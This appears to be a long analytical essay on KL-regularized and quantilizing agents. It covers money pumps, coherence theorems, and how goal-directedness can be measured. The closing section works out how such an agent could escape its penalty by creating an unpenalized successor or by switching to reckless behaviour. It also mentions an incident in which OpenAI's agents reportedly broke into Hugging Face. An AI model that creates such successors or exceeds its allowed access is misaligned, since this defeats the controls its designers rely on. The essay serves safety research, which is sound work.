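The pair could instead record only the policy that produced the final draw. Under U1, keeping any draw from pi* and redrawing from pi* are then both worth 0.620, so the agent would pay nothing to redraw. But this record leaves out the change in overall chances that Bradley and Stefánsson object to, and under U2 the agent would still pay to redraw after drawing b.

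### Should only the future count?

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that a rational agent's choice at any point should depend only on what can still happen. This principle about decision trees is called consequentialism, but it is different from the moral theory of the same name. The principle rules out the mother's reply, because Benjamin's lost chance is in the past.

Bradley and Stefánsson describe someone who prefers f to g if an event occurs, and also if it doesn't, but prefers g to f before finding out. If she follows reduction, which means ranking plans the same way as one-off choices with the same results, she will plan to choose g. But once she knows whether the event occurred, consequentialism requires her to choose f. She therefore can't satisfy both principles and also carry out her plan.

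Whether this shows that her preferences are irrational depends on whether consequentialism is an independent requirement. Gul and Lantto's *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports Machina's objection that it isn't. Consequentialism lets an agent evaluate each branch of a tree separately, much as independence lets her evaluate each part of a lottery separately. Anyone who rejects independence has already rejected that kind of separation, so the argument is circular.

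Gul and Lantto still think the argument for some restriction is worth pursuing, and Dekel and colleagues list their result among several others. Depending on the assumptions, carrying out one's plans requires no restriction on preferences (Machina), a dislike of mixing (Jerry Green), betweenness (Gul and Lantto) or full expected utility (Hammond). The regularized ranking over plain actions fails all of these standards except Machina's, because it places a mixture above both its components. It would still fail if Hammond's assumptions were weakened a little.

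Bradley and Stefánsson defend abiding by a fair coin toss because they think a chance can keep its value after the coin has landed. Their agent violates consequentialism if outcomes record only who gets the good, but formally satisfies it if outcomes also record the chances. They don't extend this defense to the preference for known odds in the Ellsberg paradox. There they see no lasting benefit in sticking to a plan after new information has changed the odds, and they reject reduction instead.

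*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes the related argument that if an agent values uncertain prospects for their own sake, its behavior over several steps can't show that it is irrational. An agent that wants its action to have a particular probability can use this defense, but a designer who only wants to prevent harm can't.

The defense can also be made too easy. An agent that has paid for three redraws could claim that it wanted "a, after three payments" all along. If outcomes are distinguished this finely, no sure loss counts as a loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers this move for an agent with cyclic preferences, who distinguishes an option from the same option "when-you-could-have-kept-A". He replies that without limits on such distinctions, any sequence of choices would be rational. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly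 when rationality requires indifference between them, and argues that rationality requires this for the agent's two options. This rule is close to Broome's, so it raises the same dispute over whether an agent may reasonably care about its own probabilities.

### The money pump against independence

A money-pump argument is meant to show that an agent with certain preferences would pay for something it could have kept for free. In the strongest versions, the agent knows every offer in advance. Foresight might stop the regularized agent from starting a long series of redraws, but Gustafsson's pump against independence works on agents with foresight.

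We can build his pump from Example A. The agent's sampler will produce a number between 0 and 1, and the agent plans to take b if the number is above 0.731 and a otherwise.

1. Before the draw, someone offers to rule out any later swap for a fee of 0.2.
2. If the agent declines and the number calls for b, someone offers to swap b for a at no charge.

An agent that evaluates afresh would accept the swap, because it prefers outcome a for certain to outcome b for certain. It can foresee that if it declines the first offer, it will end up with outcome a whatever happens, which is worth 0.307. Paying the fee preserves the random draw and is worth 0.620 − 0.2 = 0.420. The agent therefore pays 0.2 for a draw it could have had for free by declining both offers.

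The preferences behind the pump violate even a weak form of independence. The agent prefers a to b, but it prefers a mixture that gives b with probability 0.269 and a with probability 0.731 to a itself. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, stresses that versions of independence differ in the assumptions needed to defend them. His defense of the version required for the expected-utility theorem also assumes completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle. Defending the weak version requires none of these assumptions, so disputing them does not help defend the regularized agent.

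What the argument does need, according to *Money-Pump Arguments*, is the following:

- The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least where it has made no irrational choice so far.
- If it prefers one thing to another, it would pay some small amount for the difference.
- Knowingly paying for what one could keep for free is irrational, and so are preferences that force an otherwise rational agent to do so.
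- Whether a choice is rational depends only on the part of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.

Machina would reject the last of these. The mother's refusal to toss again depends on a part of the decision tree she can no longer reach, and the agent's refusal to swap b for a would too.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another way to avoid exploitation in 1990. A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even when it would otherwise choose differently. In the pump above, it draws once, declines the swap and keeps its 0.620. A sophisticated agent takes its later choices as given and plans around them, so it pays the fee.

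Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. In the simplest, the agent follows its plan against its preference at the time. He thinks this is irrational if the agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about. The agent adopted the plan because following it was better than having no plan, but by the time of the swap, having no plan is no longer an option. In another version, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. It then has no temptation to resist, but it escapes the pump by giving up the preferences that the pump targeted.

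Bradley and Stefánsson's agent is less puzzling. It foresees its later choices, as a sophisticated agent does, and carries out the toss because it prefers to at that point. Bradley and Stefánsson connect this with what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice.

A program that samples an action and immediately performs it is resolute by construction. It doesn't evaluate its options again after the draw, so nobody can offer it a swap before it acts. A program that runs in a loop and receives new input after each action makes later choices, and whether it follows its plan depends on how its objective scores those choices.

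### What coherence theorems prove

Money pumps also matter to coherence arguments about capable AI systems. Writers on AI safety have often based these arguments on "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

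The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no such theorems. He went through the results that people cite:

- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem show that preferences satisfying certain axioms have an expected-utility representation. They say nothing about losses.
- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict degrees of belief and leave preferences alone. Cox's theorem also concerns only beliefs.
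- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley accepts that there are money-pump arguments for the axioms, but they rest on further assumptions that may be false. He mainly disputes completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It can keep B without acting against a preference, because it has no preference between B and A−.

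Rohin Shah replied that Thornley's distinction between theorems and arguments was confused, since every theorem has assumptions, and he offered a simple theorem of his own. If an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds and no cycle of switches can drain money from it, its strict preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley answered that this rules out cycles but is far from showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. They disagreed less on the substance, since Shah also doubts that coherence alone gives an agent goals.

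Gustafsson objected that Thornley's policy is a form of resolute choice that he had already criticized. He argued that once A is no longer available, the agent has no reason to avoid A−. Thornley replied that Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while he himself asks what advanced artificial agents will do, and that such agents might well follow a policy that takes past options into account. Others pointed out that an agent following the policy behaves more and more as if its preferences were complete. Thornley agreed that it would behave this way after turning down a wide enough range of options.

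Thornley's policy doesn't protect the regularized agent from exploitation, because J assigns every policy a number and so leaves no gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that has drawn b and evaluates afresh when offered a strictly prefers a, so declining would go against its preference. Thornley's more general point does apply, though. Showing that violating independence would harm the agent requires a separate argument, with Decision-Tree Separability among its premises.

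### Many steps with a KL penalty

The objective that engineers use for longer tasks avoids the exploit in a different way, by charging the penalty at the time of each choice. Write pi(a|s) for the probability of action a in situation s. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. When we divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the base policy, the environment's part cancels. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

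KL(trajectories) = E[ sum over steps h of KL( pi(·|s_h), pi0(·|s_h) ) ]

where the expectation is over the situations s_h that the policy reaches. This is the chain rule for KL divergence.

The penalty can therefore be split up in the same way as the reward, and the agent can plan backwards from the end. Zhao and colleagues give the recursion, which in the notation used here is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s') ]

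V(s) = beta ln E_pi0[ exp( Q(s, a) / beta ) ]

pi*(a|s) = pi0(a|s) exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / beta )

Here s' is the next situation, and V is zero after the last step. Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then continuing optimally. V(s), the soft value, is the most the agent can expect from s onwards after subtracting penalties. It lies between the average Q under the base policy and the highest Q. At every step, the agent solves a problem of the same form as Example A, with Q in place of the reward.

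Suppose the agent first chooses between left and right, each with a base probability of 1/2. Going left leads to the choice in Example A, and going right gives a reward of 0.7 and ends the task. An ordinary reward maximizer would go left and take the reward of 1. The regularized agent foresees the penalty and its own randomizing at the second choice, so it values going left at only 0.620 and goes left 48 percent of the time. Treating the three possible trajectories as single actions and applying the one-step formula gives the same probability and the same soft value at the start, 0.661.

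When the agent reaches a later situation, its choices can no longer change its past rewards and penalties. What the original plan prescribes from that point on is therefore still the best policy, and the agent follows it. It needs neither resolve nor a memory of past risks, and it satisfies consequentialism, provided that it evaluates what remains by expected reward minus expected penalties.

We can now treat the offer to redraw in the redrawing exploit as a further step, with no more offers after it. The agent has already incurred the penalty for its first draw, so if it drew a, keeping a is worth the full reward of 1, while redrawing is worth 0.620 less the fee. The figure of 0.307 came from applying the penalty a second time, as if acting on the draw were a new decision to take a for certain. If the agent drew b, keeping b is worth 0 and redrawing is worth 0.620 less the fee, so it may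 pay for another chance at the reward. This doesn't show inconsistency, because the agent's initial plan already allowed for the offer.

These values assume that the penalty applies to every step of the trajectory, including the decision to redraw. The earlier comparisons gave different results because they applied the penalty to how often the whole procedure ended in a and in b.

A consistent plan can still lose reward to an exploiter. Suppose someone offers the agent nothing in exchange for 0.1 of reward, and the base policy accepts such offers half the time. With beta = 1, the regularized agent accepts 47.5 percent of the time and loses 4.75 on average over a hundred offers. This is optimal under J, because always refusing would incur a penalty of 0.693 each time. If the base policy accepted only one such offer in a thousand, the agent would accept about 0.09 percent of them. With beta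 = 0.001, it would almost never accept with either base policy. How much reward an exploiter can extract therefore depends on how often the base policy accepts such offers and on the penalty weight beta, and the axioms don't restrict either.

### Many steps with a quantilizer

Quantilizing has no similar chain rule. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 can make an action at most twice as likely as it is under the base policy. If it applies its rule afresh at each of ten steps, it can make a trajectory 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely.

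For example, suppose each step has two actions that the base policy takes equally often, and the proxy reward is always higher for the first. The quantilizer takes the first action every time, although the base policy would do so on only one run in 1,024. If that trajectory causes damage of 20, the expected damage is about 0.02 under the base policy and 20 under the quantilizer. Expected harm is now guaranteed only to be at most 1,024 times the base policy's, rather than at most twice. To keep the limit at twice for the whole trajectory, the designer would have to raise q to 0.933 at each step, so the quantilizer would discard only the worst 6.7 percent of the base policy each time.

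Probability ratios also compound under a KL penalty. Over ten independent repetitions of Example A, the optimal policy makes "a every time" about 45 times as likely as the base policy does. But the penalty is proportional to the divergence, which totals 1.11 nats, and planning one step at a time gives the same policy as planning the whole trajectory, unlike with the quantilizer.

A designer can restore the original bound by quantilizing over whole trajectories, but the agent may later prefer to depart from its plan. Suppose the first step offers rewards of 0 or 2 and the second offers 0 or 1, with the base policy choosing equally at both. The four trajectories earn 0, 1, 2 and 3 in total. With q = 1/2, the quantilizer picks equally between the two best, so it takes the 2 and then picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. But if it applies its rule afresh at the second step, it takes the 1 for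 certain. The best trajectory then has probability 1. Its probability under the base policy is 1/4, so the bound is 1/2.

The agent can avoid this by tracking how much of the allowance it has used. Its first action was twice as likely as under the base policy. That used the whole factor of 2, so at the second step it must follow the base policy and toss the coin. More generally, the factor left for the rest of a trajectory is 1/q divided by the ratio of probabilities so far. A quantilizer that plans this way can keep its bound over any number of steps, but two agents in the same situation, with the same future rewards, may have to act differently because of what they did earlier.

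## Does the redescribed utility show that a regularized policy is goal-directed?

An agent can carry out its plans consistently without caring what happens in the world. A goal-directed agent acts to bring about particular states of the world across varied circumstances, and much of the worry about capable AI concerns such agents. Thornley's critique, *there are no coherence theorems*, describes how writers usually argue from coherence to that worry. They claim that advanced agents will be representable as expected-utility maximizers, and that such agents are likely to look goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and resist shutdown. The pair construction represents every regularized policy as an expected-utility maximizer, so this argument would attribute the same tendencies to all of them.

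### Shah's argument

Shah argued against that inference in his 2018 essay on coherence and goal-directed behavior. He was responding to the argument that if people could spot an exploitable inconsistency in an agent much smarter than they are, the agent could spot it too and remove it. A very capable agent should therefore look coherent to us, and we should model it as an expected-utility maximizer. Shah accepted this conclusion but denied that we can infer anything about the agent's goals from it.

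Shah's utility function, which assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, fits even a robot that twitches because its motors run on random numbers. If the robot breaks down and stops twitching, the utility function must have assigned 1 to breaking down at that moment. A robot that tried to twitch as much as possible would also be an expected-utility maximizer, but unlike the random robot, it would have a reason to protect itself and gather resources.

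Shah also imagines a deterministic universe that an AI system can predict perfectly. The system would not need probabilities, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would imply little more than that its preferences are transitive. If advanced AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous in that one too, so the danger can't come from axioms about gambles.

Shah later read a paper by James Dreier on rational preference and commented that it had basically all the technical content of his own essay. Dreier thinks it misleading to describe decision theory as advice to maximize expected utility. Someone who violates the axioms has no utility function to maximize, and someone who obeys them is already maximizing one, so the advice is useless to both. Dreier also saw that dividing outcomes finely enough could make the axioms trivial. Shah added the application to AI.

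Example A shows that we learn little about a regularized policy from the label. The table gives the optimal policy for three penalty weights, first when a has the reward of 1 and then when b does.

| Beta | Probability of a | Probability of a if the reward moves to b | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.0012 |

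All three agents maximize expected utility over pairs. With beta at 0.1, the agent almost always gets the reward, wherever it is. With beta at 10, it nearly copies the base policy and hardly responds when the reward moves. This difference is what matters for goal-directedness, and it comes from beta rather than from the existence of a utility function.

The redescribed utility doesn't even determine whether the agent cares about events. U2 implies that it does, while the utility that assigns each outcome the value J of its policy implies that it doesn't. Both rank policies identically, so we can't infer a goal from the representation.

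### Which utility functions count?

Many of Shah's critics accept his construction and argue about which utility functions deserve attention. Ronny Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as an expected-utility maximizer. For the twitching robot, a program that repeatedly prints "it twitches again" is shorter than one that models the world and searches for the action that maximizes a utility function that rewards twitching. Fernandez adds that a goal-based model can save time and effort. It is usually easier to predict a chess program's next move by asking what one would do to win than by working through its code by hand, though the prediction may be less accurate.

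We can turn the shortest-program test into a rough calculation for Example A. Suppose an observer knows the base policy and wants to record the agent's choices as briefly as possible. A code designed for the base policy uses KL(pi*, pi0) more nats per choice, on average, than a code designed for the optimal policy. If stating the reward and beta takes 10 bits, or 6.93 nats, then including them makes the total record shorter after about 10 choices when beta is 0.1, 62 when beta is 1, and 5,550 when beta is 10.

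This is a sensible way to grade the agents, but if an agent faces the same choice every time, "a with probability 0.731" describes its behavior as briefly as any alternative, without reference to a goal. The reward is useful to the observer only when it changes between situations and one formula predicts the agent's choices in each new one.

Shah replied to Fernandez that the criterion proves too much if it is used to argue that a system is dangerous. Many people without technical knowledge have no better model of a laptop than that it wants something, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez answered that the definition should also cover a mouse, which is goal-directed and harmless, and that danger grows with how powerful an optimizer the best model describes. This answer seems only partly right to me, because the laptop example depends on the observer's ignorance,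 while the shortest possible program doesn't depend on what an observer knows.

Vanessa Kosoy thought Shah had misread his opponents. Kosoy took them to claim only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximization is the right mathematical model for it. Kosoy agreed that this claim has little content if any utility function is allowed, but thought it has more if only a narrower class of reward functions is allowed. For instance, requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world rules out U1 and U2, which also depend on the policy.

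Another commenter argued that any agent we can build must be far more orderly than a policy that behaves arbitrarily in every possible history, since such a policy would need a lookup table larger than the physical universe. Shah again pointed to the twitching robot, which is simple to build and has no goal. Requiring simplicity rules out most of the strange utility functions but leaves some that have nothing to do with goals.

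### Pressure toward coherence

Coherence could still make goal-directed behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that Shah's construction considers only behavior, whereas coherence also concerns the preferences and beliefs that produce the behavior. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original $5 membership. Some utility function fits this sequence, but if the program actually prefers its user to have money, it has a reason to change.

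Grace describes three ways such reasons could have an effect: the agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She expects reform to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. An agent that trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to come to want one exact sequence of trades. The reformed agent wastes less, so it more forcefully pursues whatever it wanted before. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans still exhibit the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years.

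Regularized agents fit this account badly. An agent that ranks policies by J has no conflict to resolve by lowering beta. With beta at 1, its current policy scores 0.620 and "always a" scores 0.307. Its makers chose the penalty because they distrust the reward. If agents survive by earning reward, competition could favor a lower beta, because an agent with beta at 0.1 earns almost 1 per choice and one with beta at 10 earns 0.525. But the two agents are equally coherent, so this would be selection for reward, not coherence.

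In the discussion that followed, Grace distinguished having weak goals, or some drive toward something at least some of the time, from having strong goals, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence arguments might explain a move from weak goals to strong ones, but he doubted the step from being intelligent to having even weak goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly concludes that there is a non-zero pressure, which depends on some minimal goal-directedness at the start. The agent with beta at 10 has a weak goal in Grace's sense because it slightly favors the reward, but the weakness comes from its objective, not from any inconsistency that reform could remove.

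### What would it mean for a real agent to maximize utility?

Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected-utility maximizer. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but she describes a preference as a tendency to favor some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances, which is again a fact about behavior. Ngo compares utility to a video game character's health points. We can prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but we don't know what they correspond to in a human body.

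Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would harm anyone trying to design an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolism. He thinks AI designers are in the same position as the liver designer. Adam Shimi was more hopeful that using what we know about cognition to restrict utility functions could capture most of what matters about goals.

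Part of Ngo's question is easy to answer for a regularized policy, because the reward, the base policy and beta are all written down in the training program. But the training program isn't the agent, and a trained network could output action probabilities close to the optimum without representing the reward or the penalty internally. A planner that computes the soft value of each situation before it acts is a much better candidate for an agent that literally maximizes J. Shah himself expects an explicitly represented utility function to produce goal-directed behavior most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

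### Does training supply the missing premise?

The argument resumed in 2026, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing Shah had criticized, commented under Shah's essay that the objection misses how coherence arguments work in practice. He argued that reinforcement learning based on later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles, so it would remove any preference for one exact history before the agent could act on it. He cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of what such training produces instead.

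One commenter divided the case for danger into two claims: that outcomes are what matters to the agent, and that a highly competent agent of that kind will seek power and resources. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had argued well for the first claim, and that Shah's point was only that such an argument is needed. The commenter also imagined a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care about pretend money and want the prices to show funny numbers, so that easy profits go untaken. Someone else answered that the jokers would soon run out of money and leave the trading to the coherent players. That answer works only where losing money removes a player from the game, so it too depends on what the environment selects for.

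The KL penalty complicates Yudkowsky's premise, because it makes training grade the policy as well as the outcome. In Example A, if t is the probability of a, a small increase in t changes J at the rate

1 − beta ln( t / (1 − t) )

When the policy is a fair coin, the logarithm is zero and the rate is 1, so training initially pushes toward *a* equally hard for every beta. The penalty then grows until it cancels the push, which happens when the probability of *a* reaches 52.5 percent if beta is 10 and 99.995 percent if beta is 0.1. Training grades outcomes in both cases, but only the smaller beta produces an agent that reliably gets the outcome.

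### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Describing a policy as expected-utility maximization is more informative if we settle what counts as an outcome before we look at the behavior. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* does this in a deterministic environment by placing value only on the state at a final time. Every policy is optimal if all final states are equally valuable, so the useful test is whether a policy is also optimal for some values that are not all equal. Suppose that from one starting point an agent ends in state X when it could have reached Y, and from another it ends in Y when it could have reached X. Both choices can be optimal only if X and Y are equally valuable.

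A regularized policy does badly on a test like this. If action a leads to X and action b leads to Y, a policy that sometimes takes each action can be optimal only when X and Y have the same value. This is equally true of the agent that takes action a 99.995 percent of the time and the one that takes it 52.5 percent of the time. To tell these agents apart, we need a measure that comes in degrees.

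MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define one. A decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimizes that function predicts it well. The hypothesis has to allow for imperfect agents. For each level of expected utility an agent could reach, they therefore take the policy with the most entropy at that level, which assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

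MEG(pi) = max over m of E_pi[ ln m(x) − ln(1/n) ]

where m ranges over those maximum-entropy policies. The name stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and the score says how much better the best of these policies predicts the behavior than uniform guessing does.

In the running example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction of its move has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions. A KL-regularized agent with a uniform base policy, rewards of 1 and −1, and a beta of 1.44 would behave exactly like the first mouse.

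The resemblance is no accident. Rearranging the definition gives

MEG(pi) = KL(pi, uniform) − min over m of KL(pi, m)

When the base policy is uniform, the regularized optimum is one of the maximum-entropy policies, so the last term is zero and the optimum's MEG score equals its divergence from the base policy. The MEG scores are therefore the values in the last column of the table above (0.693, 0.111 and 0.0012). In this special case, the penalty subtracts beta from the objective for each nat of goal-directedness toward the proxy reward. Since the last term is never negative, limiting a policy's divergence from a uniform base policy also limits how goal-directed the policy can be toward any utility function over the actions.

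This does not hold for other base policies. Suppose the base policy takes action a 26.9 percent of the time. With beta at 1, the optimal policy takes it 50 percent of the time. Training has moved the policy 0.120 nats toward the reward, but its MEG score has fallen from 0.111 to zero. The base policy scored 0.111 because the measure treats reliably avoiding the reward as equally goal-directed as reliably getting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give avoidance a negative score instead. Goal-directed behavior can also come from the base policy. A base policy that imitates people will imitate their pursuit of goals, and a large beta preserves that behavior.

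Scores also depend on how much there is to decide. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and this evidence accumulates with each choice. The agent with beta at 10 scores as much in total across 555 independent repetitions of Example A as the agent with beta at 0.1 does in a single choice. A high total can therefore result from a strong goal-directed tendency or just from many choices.

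In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues used a Bayesian approach to compute the probability that an observed system is an agent with a goal and not "just a device". The approach gives higher prior probability to utility functions that a short program can compute, and it assumes that an agent picks the best action except for occasional random choices. MacDermott and colleagues describe this approach as the closest to their own.

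The result depends on how many mistakes an observer expects an agent to make. Suppose the observer assumes that agents choose at random a tenth of the time, so an agent seeking a would take it 95 percent of the time. The observer compares this hypothesis with a fair coin toss. When beta is 0.1, each choice by the regularized agent provides an average of 0.64 nats of evidence for the agent hypothesis. When beta is 1, each choice provides an average of 0.15 nats for the coin hypothesis, even though the agent takes a nearly three times as often as b. An observer who expected enough mistakes would favor the agent hypothesis in this case too.

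### Is there a fact about how goal-directed a system is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. In one objection, they imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every policy is then optimal, so wandering at random looks the same as seeking cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure gives zero when a system can't affect the utility in question. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviors tie. The tie seems harmless, since no behavior in that grid could be evidence of whether the mouse seeks cheese.

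Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. Each extra condition gives a different goal that could fit the same behavior. Redescription is permissive because of this freedom to choose the goal, and MEG doesn't remove it. With Shah's utility as the candidate goal, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MEG is informative only if someone chooses the candidate goals without looking at the policy first.

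Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If the two compete for the cheese, whether a move is good for one depends on how the other decides, and a mouse that walks away may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The computation needed to solve for an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. When a program deals with people or other programs, the single-agent model may give a wrong account of what the program is trying to do.

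Tom Everitt and colleagues first estimate what an agent is capable of and then ask how far it uses that capability for the task. This distinction suits regularized policies because the agent with beta at 10 could take action a every time but doesn't. Xu and Rivera instead train classifiers to recognize the internal states of models trained on sparse rewards, assuming that sparse rewards are associated with goal-directedness. This comes closer to what Ngo asked for, but the classifier still has to distinguish one goal from a slightly more specific one.

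Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Scores under one fixed model can still be compared. With a uniform base policy and the reward as the candidate goal, the model fits the agent with beta at 0.1 far better than the agent with beta at 10.

### Do language models' stated preferences fit a utility function?

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied the idea of fixed outcomes to language models. They had the models choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices. A Thurstonian model treats each outcome's utility as varying around an average, and the chance of choosing one outcome over another depends on the gap between the averages relative to the variation. The researchers reported that it fitted the choices of larger language models better, including choices that involved lotteries.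 Because the experimenters write the outcomes, a language model can fail this test, for example by having cyclic preferences.

Critics pointed out that the order of the two options sometimes influenced the answer more than their content did. The experimenters had asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, and a defender of the study added that order is just one of many sources of variation that a Thurstonian model allows for. But combining the orders can hide how the model being tested chooses, because a model that always picks the first option will appear exactly indifferent between all options.

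Regularization also makes the fitted utilities ambiguous. The reward difference between a and b in Example A is 1, but if a model's answers followed the optimal policy, the fitted gap would be 3.9 standard deviations with beta at 0.1, 0.62 with beta at 1, and 0.06 with beta at 10. A small reward difference with a weak penalty can produce the same answers as a larger one with a stronger penalty, so the fitted utilities describe the policy, not the reward behind it. They also can't show whether the model prefers to randomize, since the Thurstonian model treats all inconsistency as variation in utility.

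### Taking the utility literally

Suppose we nevertheless build an agent that plans over many steps to maximize J. The penalty covers only the agent's own choices. The agent will face Example A many times, but it can first create a successor that has no penalty and will take action a every time on its behalf. The base policy creates this successor with probability 0.001, so an agent that creates it for certain incurs a one-time penalty of beta ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9 beta. From then on, the agent gets a reward of 1 per choice, instead of the lower soft value it would get by choosing for itself.

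| Beta | One-time cost | Gain per later choice | Later choices that make creating the successor more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.069 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.380 | 19 |
| 10 | 69 | 0.488 | 142 |

With beta at 1 and 30 later choices, the agent creates the successor 98.9 percent of the time. A larger beta postpones this but doesn't prevent it. Even the agent that looked least goal-directed in a single choice almost always creates the successor once enough reward is at stake.

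The loophole arises because the chain rule for KL divergence leaves out everything the environment does. The successor is part of the environment, so the penalty doesn't cover what the successor does. Writing the policy into the outcome doesn't close the loophole, because the pair records only the agent's policy, not the successor's. A designer could extend the penalty to successors, but would then have to specify which later events count as a successor's choices and which base policy to compare them with.

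How serious this is depends on beta and on how likely the base policy is to create a successor. For a language model, creating one might require writing a long program that has probability e^−100 under the base policy, which incurs a penalty of 100 beta. With beta at 0.001, that penalty is a tenth of the reward for one correct answer. If the base policy would never create a successor, the penalty is infinite. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 behaves differently, since it creates the successor at most 10 percent of the time however many choices follow.

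An agent might also try to change its own penalty. Shah's essay cites Daniel Dewey's point about agents that can alter how they evaluate actions. If the agent judges the change by its new standard, lowering beta looks attractive because the same policy scores higher. If it judges by its current standard, rewriting the penalty brings no benefit in itself. But the current standard still permits the successor, and a version of the agent that no longer counts as making its own choices would be such a successor.

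The single rare action is a special case of a wider problem. Suppose the base policy is a mixture that gives weight w to reckless behavior, perhaps because it was trained on many people and assigns some probability to the next one being reckless. Every trajectory is then at least w times as likely under the base policy as under the reckless behavior. So the total regularization penalty for switching to that behavior is at most beta ln(1/w), however long the behavior lasts. With w at 0.001, the limit is again 6.9 beta.

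Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and colleagues developed this argument in 2024 for base policies that predict a trusted person's actions by Bayesian reasoning. Such a predictor must assign some probability to simple behavior in new situations, even if the trusted person would never act that way, and an agent that seeks reward can exploit this while diverging little from the base policy. They thought the systems of the time were too weak to show the exact failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found signs that it could matter in practice. Making such behavior a thousand times rarer in the base policy, from a probability of 0.001 to one in a million, only doubles the upper limit on the divergence penalty, to 13.8 beta.
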